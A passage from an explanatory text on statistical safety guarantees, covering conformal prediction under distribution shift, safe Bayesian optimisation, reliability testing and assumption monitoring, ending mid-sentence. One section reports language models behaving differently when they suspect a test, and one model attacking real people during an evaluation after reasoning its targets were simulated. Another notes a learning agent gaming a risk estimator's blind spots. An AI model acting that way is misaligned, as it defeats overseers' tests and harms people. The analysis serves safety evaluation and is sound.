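Suppose 10 of 100 calibration batches ran on hot days, and in summer half of all days are hot. Each hot-day batch gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each other batch gets 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, so the ten hot-day batches carry half of the total weight of 100. The engineer sorts the scores as before but adds up weights instead of counting batches. She also includes the new batch's weight, placing it above all the scores because the new batch's score is unknown.

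For a new batch on a hot day, the total weight is 105, and 95% of that is 99.75. If the largest score came from a hot day, the weights of the lower scores add up to only 95, so q has to be the largest score. Without the weights, q would be the 96th smallest of the 100 scores. By a common rule of thumb, weighting also reduces the information in the 100 batches to that of about 36 unweighted ones.

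The coverage guarantee is exact if the ratios are right and a batch on a hot day behaves as hot-day batches did before. A change in the inputs but not in their relation to the outcome is called covariate shift. Weights for hot days do not correct for an ageing heater, which changes the outcome on every kind of day. If the tank never ran on a hot day during calibration, the ratio for hot days is infinite and no finite margin is valid.

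### Planning for the worst nearby distribution

An engineer who doesn't know how the distribution will change may still be able to bound how far it will move. Robust conformal prediction sets a margin that works for every distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration distribution. If the total variation distance is at most ρ, the engineer aims for coverage of 1 − α + ρ, so that a loss of ρ still leaves 1 − α. With α = 0.05 and ρ = 0.04, the target becomes 99%, which takes at least 99 calibration batches instead of 19. Once ρ reaches α, the target is 100% and the only valid margin is infinite. For the ageing heater, ρ is about 0.10, so this method can't give a 95% guarantee with a finite margin, although an extra 0.5 °C would fully restore the guarantee.

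Rahaman and colleagues describe a better fit for such cases, which Liviu Aolaritei and co-workers published in 2025. It uses Lévy–Prokhorov sets, which have two limits. Every score may move by up to ε, and a share ρ of the cases may change in any way at all. For K calibration scores, the margin is

the score at level 1 − β + ρ, plus ε, where β = α + (α − ρ − 2)/K

Suppose the engineer has 1,000 batches, wants 95% coverage, and allows for up to 0.5 °C of ageing and for something entirely new in up to 2% of batches. The margin is the 972nd score plus 0.5 °C, instead of the 951st score. The engineer has to supply both limits, and a faulty valve that affects 3% of batches would invalidate the guarantee.

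A smaller shift requires a smaller allowance, so Rahaman and colleagues try to generate calibration data that match current conditions. They train a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic samples, to produce prediction errors for a given value of an observable quantity, such as traffic density. The planner measures that quantity, generates new errors for it, and adds a robust margin to cover the difference between generated and real errors.

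The test used a simulated two-lane corridor, where a vehicle had to avoid two other moving agents. Across ten test environments, the other agents' destinations were further to the side from one to the next. The diffusion model learned from five of them, and the observable quantity was the agents' average sideways speed. The target was 90% safety over a whole run.

When the calibration data came from a single fixed environment, a vehicle that planned its route only once often violated the safety distance. Calibrating on generated data without the robust margin still led to violations. With the margin, the vehicle was almost perfectly safe in all ten environments, and the predictions reached their 90% coverage. Replanning at every step also prevented many collisions, even where coverage had fallen, so a good safety record doesn't mean the prediction regions were valid.

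Four of the five unseen environments lay between environments the diffusion model had learned from, so the experiment provides little evidence about a new kind of shift. One of the two versions of the robust margin also has a gap, because it requires a bound on the largest distance but takes the size of the shift from a formula that bounds a root-mean-square distance. For the tank, a root-mean-square distance of 0.5 °C would allow 1% of the errors to move by 5 °C. A Lévy–Prokhorov set with ε = 5 °C and ρ = 0.01 would cover that case, but the margin would be far larger.

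### Adjusting the margin after each miss

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method in 2021 that makes no assumption about the distribution. It treats the miss rate used to compute the interval as a dial and turns it after every case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the interval at step t missed and 0 otherwise, α is the target and γ is the step size. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.0095, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. After T steps, the average error rate satisfies

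|average error − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

For γ = 0.01, T = 1,000 and a starting level of 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.96/10, or 9.6 percentage points. This bound alone would allow a method with a 5% target to miss up to 14.6% of the time.

The proof gives a better answer for the direction that matters to safety. Adding up the rule over all steps shows that

number of misses − αT = (α₁ − αₜ₊₁) / γ, with t = T

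A level of 0 or below gives an infinite interval, which cannot miss, so the level never falls below −γ. The right-hand side is therefore at most (0.05 + 0.01)/0.01 = 6, and the method can miss at most 56 times in 1,000 steps. Most of the 9.6-point margin allows for too few misses. The margin becomes dangerous if the method starts with very narrow intervals, because it then takes many misses to widen them.

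The guarantee covers only the average miss rate over time, so misses can cluster. After a winter of 500 batches without a miss, the level would have risen to 0.30. If conditions then changed abruptly, the method could miss 32 times in a row before the interval became infinite. Useless predictions can also meet the average. If every finite interval missed, the method would eventually give an infinite interval 19 times out of 20, and its miss rate would be exactly 5%.

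An infinite interval leaves a robot no room to move. In *CoCoNav* (2026), a study of robots moving through simulated crowds, the adaptive margins repeatedly reached the infinite bound when the pedestrians' behaviour shifted. With eight pedestrians, two variants with bounded margins got the robot to its goal in every run, taking about 29 seconds on average. But the proof above relies on the infinite interval to stop the misses, so a bounded margin needs a different proof.

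The method also needs feedback soon after each step on whether the interval missed. If a miss means a collision, the feedback about misses comes from actual collisions.

### A violation rate for SafeOpt

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) applies this kind of feedback to SafeOpt, whose guarantee depends on the norm bound B. Its method, SAFE-BOCP, keeps a running score Δ, which rises after an unsafe trial and falls a little after a safe one. The method sets the multiplier β so that a normal variable has probability Δ of falling within β standard deviations of its mean. For example, a Δ of 0.95 gives β = 1.96. Once Δ reaches 1, β is infinite, and the search returns to the settings the engineer knew to be safe at the start.

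The share of unsafe trials then stays at or below a chosen α, whatever the unknown function is and however wrong the kernel is. When the readings are noisy, the method counts a trial as unsafe unless its reading clears the limit by a set margin, and the guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ. For this, the engineer needs a bound on how often large noise occurs.

This is a much weaker promise than SafeOpt's. SafeOpt is supposed to avoid every unsafe trial with high probability, while SAFE-BOCP with α = 0.1 allows five overheated batches in 50. The theorem covers every positive α, but its proof fails for very small ones. The method works towards an internal target of

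(Tα − 1 − (1 − Δ₁)/η) / (T − 1)

where Δ₁ is the starting score and η the step size. The proof needs this number to be positive, so the permitted number of unsafe trials, Tα, has to be more than one. With T = 100, α = 1%, Δ₁ = 0 and η = 0.1, the internal target is −0.10, and the method could make ten unsafe trials instead of one.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on an artificial problem with a constraint function of known norm. In one test, both used a kernel whose length scale was three times too long, and the target violation rate was 30% over 50 trials. SafeOpt's violation rate was above 30% for a considerable part of the run, while SAFE-BOCP's stayed within the target throughout. In tests of 20 trials with a 10% target, SafeOpt had no violations when both the kernel and B were right, but exceeded 10% when either was wrong. SAFE-BOCP met the target in all of these tests.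 With a correct kernel and a valid B, it also found slightly better solutions, reaching 84.5% of the best possible value, compared with about 83% for SafeOpt.

Another of their tests involved film recommendations and counted a recommendation as unsafe if the user rated the film below 4 out of 5. A violation rate is a sensible measure there because a few disliked films do no harm. It would be sensible for the tank only if the plant could tolerate an occasional overheated batch.

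### When a new plan changes what others do

If pedestrians react to the car, the planner from the last section has a circular problem. The safety margin determines the car's route, the route affects how people walk, and their new paths require a different margin. Recording new walks doesn't solve this, because the recordings show how people reacted to the old route.

The method in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* assumes a limit on how strongly people react. Let r be the current margin, q the margin that fresh data support under the current plan, and κ the furthest that a person's path can move for each metre of change in the margin. The next margin r′ then has to satisfy

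r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|

If q is smaller than r, the smallest solution is r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ). In a test with simulated quadcopters, the first margin r was 8 m, the data supported a margin q of 1.31 m, and κ was 0.6, so the next margin r′ was 3.82 m. The planner then collected data under the new plan and repeated the calculation. After five updates, the margin was about 1 m.

In a simulation with one car and one pedestrian, coverage fell far below its target without the full correction. The target was 90% coverage of the pedestrian's whole path, and the predictor ignored the pedestrian's tendency to move away from the car. When the planner kept its first calibration, coverage fell to almost zero. When it recalibrated after every update but left out the κ term, coverage was also near zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the plan had stopped changing. With the full correction, coverage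 stayed at the target from the beginning. Coverage does not measure collisions, which were less likely here because the pedestrian kept away from the car.

In the quadcopter test, every version avoided all collisions, with or without the correction. The other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves, so a new plan hardly changed their behaviour.

The guarantee depends on κ, which raises the same difficulty as the slope limit L in LoSBO. If a pedestrian waits for a car at 30 km/h but crosses in front of one at 29 km/h, the pedestrian's behaviour changes abruptly, and no finite κ covers such a jump. The theory guarantees that the margin will settle down only if κ is below 1/3, so the quadcopters' good behaviour at κ = 0.6 was an experimental result. Each update also has a 5% chance of drawing misleading data. Over 20 updates, the union bound on the chance that at least one does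 so reaches 100%, so the method does not guarantee that all 20 are safe.

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the idea to teams of robots, where changing one robot's margin alters the paths of the others. Robots' errors on the same mission depend on one another, so the method counts each mission as one case. A designer can require, for example, that at least four out of five robots stay within their error bounds. The guarantee again requires a limit on how much changing the margins can increase the errors.

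The problem is easier when the world responds to each action as it did before and only the mix of actions changes. The density ratio is the probability that the new controller takes an action divided by the probability that the old one took it, and the engineer can calculate both exactly. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use this ratio in *Conformal Policy Control* to estimate the risk of an untested controller from the records of a safe one. Suppose the old controller used a high heater setting for 10% of batches, and 20% of those batches overheated, compared with 1% of the others. A new controller that used the high setting half the time would have a risk of 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 1% = 10.5%. This calculation is no longer valid if the world adapts to the new controller, as when pedestrians learn that a new car always gives way and start stepping out in front of it.

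### Choosing the action that looks safest

The selection effect that misled the engineer searching for a heater setting also misleads a controller that chooses actions by comparing risk estimates. Suppose it has 100 possible actions, each with a true risk of 5%, and it estimates each risk with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 2 percentage points. The lowest of the 100 errors is on average 2.5 standard deviations, or 5 percentage points, below zero. The action with the lowest estimate therefore has an estimated risk of about 0%, but its true risk is 5%.

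When the actions differ in true risk, choosing the one with the lowest estimate reduces the true risk on average, but by less than estimated. If the true risks vary around 5% with a standard deviation of 1 point, the chosen action has a true risk of about 3.9% on average, while its estimate is again around zero. Searching over more actions widens the gap between the estimate and the true risk. With 10,000 equally risky actions, the lowest estimate would be almost 8 points too low.

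One remedy is to retest the chosen action on data that played no part in choosing it. Another is to raise each limit to account for the number of actions. A 95% upper limit for a single action adds 3.3 points to its estimate, so the action that looks safest would typically get a limit of 3.3%, which is below its true risk of 5%. For all 100 limits to hold together with 95% probability, the engineer has to add 6.6 points, which puts that action's limit above its true risk.

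The engineer can also calibrate the whole procedure instead of the separate estimates. Clarke and Stellato (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization*, do this for optimisation software. Such software often finds the best solution long before it can prove that no better one exists, so they use a neural network to predict repeatedly how far the current solution is from the best. A run can include hundreds of predictions, and one of them is likely to be too optimistic, so simply stopping at the first favourable one would be a mistake. Clarke and Stellato treat each past run as one case and choose a stopping threshold so that, in the required share of runs, the solution was already close enough to the best when a prediction first crossed it. On six families of problems, this cut computing time by more than 60%, with a 95% guarantee that the solution was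 within 0.1% of the best. To do the same for the tank, the engineer would need a record of many complete searches and of whether the setting chosen in each was safe.

Independent errors of similar size are the mild case. Suppose a planner can choose among a million plans, and for ten of them the estimator gives a risk of 0% when the true risk is 50%. Every other plan has an estimate of at least 1%. A calibration set of 1,000 random plans has a 99% chance of containing none of the ten, so the estimator will look excellent. But a planner that looks for the lowest estimate will choose one of the ten every time. In terms of total variation, ρ is almost 1, so the coverage guarantee is useless. An agent that learns by trial and error can also come to choose these plans, without anyone intending it, if it is rewarded for every plan that passes the estimator.

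A limit on the density ratio gives some protection even against unknown blind spots. If the new controller never chooses any plan more than c times as often as the old one did, then

failure rate of the new controller ≤ c × failure rate of the old controller

If the old controller chose plans at random and c = 10, the new controller would choose one of the ten bad plans at most 0.01% of the time.

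Prinster and colleagues build their method on such a limit. Choosing the least cautious controller that looks safe would again favour underestimated risks, so they start from the safe controller and raise c step by step. They accept a value only if it and all lower values pass a test that includes an allowance for the unknown next case. The resulting bound on the average risk accounts for this selection, provided the choice of c does not depend too heavily on any single data point. In experiments on designing biological molecules, a moderate risk limit improved the results because fewer trials were wasted on unusable molecules. However, the new controller can never take an action that the old one never took, even if that action would be good.

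### Tests that the system recognises

Safety tests of AI systems also rely on exchangeability. If a language model completes 1,000 test tasks without a dangerous action, the rate of dangerous actions is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, provided that real tasks are like the test tasks in every way that affects the model's behaviour. That condition fails if the model can tell it is being tested and acts differently as a result.

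In the worst case, a model behaves well on every task it identifies as a possible test. If it identifies 95% of the test tasks this way, only the other 5% are informative. Only 50 of 1,000 clean tests would then count, and the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of dangerous actions would be 5.8% instead of 0.3%.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) quotes figures from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scored how far any awareness of a test had shaped what the model did. The score linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic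 gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on behaviour. A safety guarantee needs that estimate, because the suspicion reduces the guarantee's coverage only if it changes the model's behaviour.

A model that mistakes real use for a test may also do harm that it would otherwise avoid. During a cyber-security evaluation at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated as part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers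 recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

None of the corrections for distribution shift works well here. Reweighting requires knowing how often the model suspects a test in real use, and having enough test cases in which it suspects nothing. If the model suspected a test in 95% of tests but only 10% of real tasks, ρ would be at least 0.85, far too large for a worst-case margin. Online adjustment requires someone to notice failures in real use, which would be hard if the model behaved well whenever it suspected someone was watching. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026), which draws on tests of models before their release, reports that several of the properties that allow monitors to catch an AI system are already weakening.

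## The probability of failure once the assumptions may be false

A certificate's assumptions, A, are false if a norm bound is set too low or a language model recognises its tests. The inequality P(violation | A) ≤ δ is still true, but it puts no limit on the real risk. Before running the tank, the engineer needs the overall probability of a violation, including the cases where A fails.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, work out this probability for scientific reports about catastrophes. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the report's argument is sound. Then

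P(X) = P(A) P(X | A) + P(¬A) P(X | ¬A)

where ¬A means that A is false. The report supplies only P(X | A). Suppose this is one in a billion, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and the catastrophe would have a probability of one in a thousand if it did. The last term is then one in a million, so the total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument was flawed.

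Designers of fault-tolerant computers had already used the same idea, estimating the probability that a design assumption holds and including it in the failure calculation, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) describe in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. When nobody can estimate P(X | ¬A), the probability of failure if the assumption is false, Littlewood and Strigini suggest the cautious default of assuming that the system always fails in that case.

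### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues split the probability that an argument is sound into three factors:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculation correct)

"Adequate" means accurate enough for the question. Newton's mechanics is adequate for most asteroids, though not exactly true. The paper's example of a failed theory is the one behind Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, which he made before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. A calculation error destroyed a Mars spacecraft in 1999, when one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

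For the tank, the theory might be that the peak temperature depends only on the heater setting, and an unknown side reaction would make that false. The model includes the kernel and the norm bound. The calculation includes the code, which could contain an error like the extra factor of 2 in the SafeOpt multiplier. Such errors are common even when lives depend on the answer. Ord and colleagues cite hospital studies that found dose errors in 1% to 2% of drug administrations, and they consider one error per thousand simple calculations a reasonable guess for risk analysts.

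Their main case is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened, some people feared it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have long caused similar collisions in space without destroying the stars, and from this they calculated a risk below two in a billion per year. If each of the roughly 30 steps in their argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the calculated bound on the risk.

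The argument from the Earth's survival had a flaw. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year.

### When a smaller δ stops helping

Suppose a SafeOpt certificate for the tank has δ = 0.01, and the engineer sees a 5% chance that the norm bound is too low. In the earlier experiments on artificial functions, a norm bound of a quarter of the true value made 13% of runs unsafe on the worst function. With that figure, the overall probability of an unsafe run is at most

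0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.13 = 0.016

or 1.6%. If the engineer reduces δ to one in a million, the part due to δ almost vanishes, but the part due to the norm bound stays at 0.65%. The total is still about 0.7%.

The two parts of the total are equal when δ is about 0.7%. Below that, most of the risk comes from the chance that the norm bound is false, and reducing δ achieves little. Going from δ = 0.1% to one in a million lowers the total from 0.75% to 0.65%. Keeping δ at 0.1% and halving the chance that the bound is false, from 5% to 2.5%, lowers it to 0.42%.

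The overall probability of failure also depends on the failure rate when the norm bound is wrong. The observed rate averaged 0.86% over all 100 functions and was 13% for the worst one, while Littlewood and Strigini's cautious default is to assume 100%. The table shows the overall probability of failure for each of these three rates, assuming a 5% probability that the bound is wrong.

| δ | Failure rate 0.86% if the bound is wrong | Failure rate 13% | Failure rate 100% |
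|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% | 1.6% | 6.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.14% | 0.75% | 5.1% |
| One in a million | 0.04% | 0.65% | 5.0% |

Reducing δ also raises the multiplier β, which makes up for part of the error in B. The failure rate under a wrong norm bound therefore depends somewhat on δ, though these sums treat it as fixed. But β grows very slowly as δ shrinks. In the tank example with one reading and B = 2.5, β is 6.2 for δ = 0.01 and 8.2 for δ = one in a million. If the true norm is 10, the correct multiplier for δ = 0.01 is 13.7. To reach it by reducing δ alone, the engineer would need a δ of about 5 × 10⁻²⁷.

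### Is P(A) only a guess?

The tank's function either satisfies the norm bound or doesn't, so the 5% is a degree of belief, not a frequency. The total is therefore a degree of belief too, even though δ is a frequency over repeated draws of the measurement noise. An engineer might object that adding a guess to a calculated number makes the result less trustworthy.

Ord and colleagues concede that P(A), the probability that an argument is sound, can't be estimated accurately, but argue that even a crude value changes how people should interpret a very small risk estimate. They start from the retraction rate for biomedical papers, which is about six in 100,000. One statistical analysis estimated that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of flawed arguments is probably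 higher. Leaving P(A) out of the calculation is equivalent to assuming it is 1.

Past experience can sometimes replace part of the guess. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past uses and the engineer starts with no other information, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Littlewood and Strigini apply this formula to software development. If norm bounds chosen in the same way had been valid for 18 similar tanks, P(A) would be 19/20, or 95%. Reducing the doubt to 0.1% would require valid bounds for 998 tanks. Littlewood and Strigini warn that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two projects are. Norm bounds are also harder to count as successes, because readings can refute a bound but never confirm it.

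Doubt about an argument can also lower the risk. Ord and colleagues agree that this can happen in general, but argue that it does not when P(X | A) is extremely small, because almost any value of P(X | ¬A) will then be larger. This is convincing for one in a billion but less so for the δ = 1% of many learned certificates. If P(X | ¬A) is the average failure rate of 0.86%, the 5% doubt slightly lowers the total, from 1% to 0.99%. At δ = one in a million, the same rate would raise the total to more than 400 times δ.

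They also apply their argument to itself. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should accept the reported one in a billion. The 10% chance that they are right still raises the estimate to about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure.

### What failure-free tests can establish

An engineer who tests the finished system doesn't need P(A), because the tests measure P(X) directly. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

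(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. About 300 clean batches give an upper limit of 1%, and fewer than 200 are enough to check the 1.6% above. To show that the risk is below one in a million, the engineer needs about three million clean batches, which would take more than 8,000 years at one a day.

Butler and Finelli did this kind of calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) for aircraft computers that are allowed a failure probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single computer on test would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 computers tested in parallel would run for an average of 114 years before the first failure.

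In data from six programs, the failure rate fell steadily as programmers fixed errors during testing. Even if that trend continued until the rate reached the target, finding the last error that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Even a system that receives only one input a month could be tested in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. At that speed, the engineer could simulate three million batches in three and a half days. But the engineer would then also have to assume that the simulator is accurate, which may be false.

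Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. If a program has run for t hours without failing and the assessor has no other information, it has an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the assessor would need to have already seen a billion. A strong prior can reduce the testing needed, but then the conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior. In their example, an assessor who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test must already believe in those odds before the test.

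Some regulators therefore limit how much reliability anyone may claim. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry that barred analysts from ever assuming that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the international standard IEC 61508 also recognises that extreme reliability is hard to demonstrate by statistical testing.

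### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor often knows something about a system before testing it, but not enough to justify a full prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that evidence supports, then finds the worst conclusion that follows from any prior consistent with those beliefs.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this to self-driving cars. Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the rate of fatal accidents per mile is at most ε, the developers' goal, and wants to show that it is below some higher limit p. The worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p, because a car that barely misses the limit is the unsafe car most likely to pass the test. After n miles without a fatality, the confidence that the rate is below p is at least

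θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/n rule, it takes 275 million fatality-free miles to show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are at least as safe. If the developers aimed for a rate ε that is 100 times lower, and the assessor is already 90% confident that they met it, 69 million fatality-free miles are enough to reach the same conclusion. With only 10% prior confidence, it takes 476 million. No amount of driving can support an upper limit below ε, because the assessor's stated beliefs allow every car that meets the goal to have a rate of exactly ε.

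The saving is justified only if there is good evidence for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from a simple backup system without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. The 90% would be hard to justify for a car whose safety depended entirely on a neural network.

Developers also retrain learned systems, so the tests may have been run on an older version. Suppose the old version has completed the 69 million miles, and the assessor is 99% confident that the new one is at least as safe. The new version then needs about 19 million miles of its own. If that confidence is only 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed. It needs more because the assessor had 90% confidence that the old version met the goal and has no such direct evidence about the new one.

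A prior that is the worst case for one question can be too optimistic for another. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that whether a prior is conservative depends on the observations, the stated beliefs, the statistical model and the claim. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show how much this dependence can matter for a car's safety monitor, which can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should.

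In one of the paper's examples, the monitor makes its first mistake after about 900 billion correct decisions. If the log doesn't record the type of mistake, the supposedly conservative analysis requires about ten billion more correct decisions to restore 95% confidence. An analysis that uses the type of mistake requires about ten trillion. With weaker prior beliefs, no number would be enough, because the worst-case prior can assign zero probability to a good monitor making that type of mistake, in which case a single one would prove that the monitor is bad.

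The 3/n rule and the formula above both assume independent trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) studies what happens without this assumption, and the 2025 paper cites its finding that small departures from independence can have a significant effect. In the 2026 paper's example, if the assessor has any doubt about independence, the worst-case confidence rises at first as the run of correct decisions gets longer, but eventually falls towards zero. A very long run of correct decisions may only mean that conditions have stayed easy, as when a tank has never run in hot weather.

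### Monitoring the assumptions during use

Another approach is to keep checking A while the system runs. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues first prove that a system is safe under explicit assumptions. For each assumption, they then build a monitor that uses recent observations to estimate the probability that the assumption holds, and they calibrate the monitors on past runs. Finally, they combine the estimates. For example, if two assumptions are independent and each holds with probability 90%, both hold with probability 81%.

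They tested this on the hill-climbing Mountain Car and on a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. For the car, one monitor estimated whether the starting position and sensor errors were within the range the proof covered. The other checked whether the last six observations fitted the assumed equations of motion, which they might not if the hill was steeper than expected. The underwater vehicle had similar monitors, and in a third of its runs a fin could jam.

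The product of the two probabilities predicted safety fairly well. A randomly chosen safe case received a higher combined estimate than an unsafe one 78% of the time for the car and 82% for the underwater vehicle, compared with 66% to 80% for the individual monitors. However, the combined estimates were off by an average of 13 percentage points for the car and 11 for the underwater vehicle, so they were too imprecise to reliably distinguish a 1% chance of failure from a 5% chance.

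The experiments also provide values for P(X | ¬A). When the assumptions were false, the car failed in 82% of cases and the underwater vehicle in 94%. These rates are probably higher than usual, because the researchers looked for assumptions whose failure would predict danger. But they show that P(X | ¬A) can be well above the 13% used for the tank. At a failure rate of 82%, a 5% chance that the assumptions are false adds 4.1 percentage points to the overall risk.

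Ruchkin and colleagues recalibrated the monitors with a heavier penalty for overconfidence to make them more cautious. This worked for the underwater vehicle. For the car, one monitor became more cautious on average, but less so in the predictions where its confidence was at least 90%. These are the predictions that an operator would rely on to keep going. The researchers suggest using such monitors as "an early warning rather than a final arbiter of safety".

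A monitor calibrated on past runs also relies on assumptions, and new conditions can break these along with the assumptions it is supposed to check. Ruchkin and colleagues mention monitoring the assumptions of other monitors as a long-term goal, but that leads to a regress because the additional monitors need calibration data too.

The engineer can stop once the remaining risk is small enough. Suppose δ = 0.1% and a monitor shuts the tank down in time in 80% of the cases where a wrong norm bound would otherwise cause an unsafe run. The total risk then falls from 0.75% to 0.23%. But the engineer can estimate that 80% only from failures that somebody has already seen or simulated. If the thermometer drifts, the monitor and the Gaussian process will receive the same false readings, and the monitor may not detect the problem.

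### When a second argument helps

Ord and colleagues argue that even though any argument may be flawed, a very low risk can be justified if a second argument covers cases in which the first one fails. Their example is a 2008 study of whether the Large Hadron Collider could produce dangerous black holes. According to several physical theories, any such black holes would decay almost immediately. If they didn't, they could be dangerous in a collider yet harmless when produced by cosmic rays only if they lost their electric charge, which current physics suggests stable black holes could not do. If that was also wrong, cosmic rays would have produced black holes that destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars long before they reached their observed ages.

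Ord and colleagues considered the combined argument much stronger than any one of the arguments in it, but they still wanted more analysis. As an illustration, they supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that the combined argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. The probability of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good basis for such a low figure.

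Suppose the tank has two certificates, each with δ = 0.01% and a 5% chance of resting on a false assumption. If those chances are independent, both assumptions are false with probability 0.25%. If the failure rate is then 13%, the overall risk is at most about 0.04%, compared with 0.66% for one certificate.

If a faulty thermometer accounts for one percentage point of each assumption's 5% chance of failure, the probability that both fail rises almost fivefold, to about 1.2%, and the overall risk rises to 0.16%. The second certificate still helps, but most of the remaining risk comes from the thermometer. A Gaussian process bound and a conformal margin computed from the same batches would share this weakness, even though their mathematical assumptions are very different.

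Software engineers found the same problem when they asked separate teams to write programs for the same task, hoping that the programs would fail on different inputs. Littlewood and Strigini report that this improved reliability in experiments, but by much less than it would have if the programs failed independently. The teams sometimes made similar mistakes. Even without similar mistakes, some inputs are harder than others, so an input that causes one program to fail is more likely to cause another to fail. Two neural networks trained on the same data will probably be unreliable in the same unfamiliar situations.

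Tests can't easily establish independence either. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 inputs and are independent, they should fail together once in ten billion. The 3/n rule requires 30 billion tests without a joint failure to confirm that. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability levels that aircraft need.

A second argument is most useful when it relies on different data, theory and people. Ord and colleagues recommend independent replication and a separate "red team" assigned to argue that the risk is real. For the tank, a mechanical switch that cuts the heater's power at 74 °C would probably add more safety than another statistical bound, because it works without the learned model or its thermometer. Technicians can also test the switch thousands of times on a bench without overheating a batch.

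## Reporting a guarantee to decision-makers

An engineer computes the certificate for the tank, but a plant manager usually decides whether to rely on it. The manager may see only the sentence "the search is safe with probability 99%", which leaves out the period the guarantee covers and the engineer's doubts about the norm bound.

### What the manager needs to know

The manager needs to know which unsafe event the certificate covers, for what period, for which tank and operating conditions, and what the probability is taken over. The engineer should also list each assumption with the evidence for it, and report how often the method failed in tests where that assumption was false. The manager also needs a list of changes that would invalidate the certificate, since the engineer may have left by the time they happen.

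For the SafeOpt search from the last section, with δ = 0.01 and a 5% chance that the norm bound is too low, the sentence could become:

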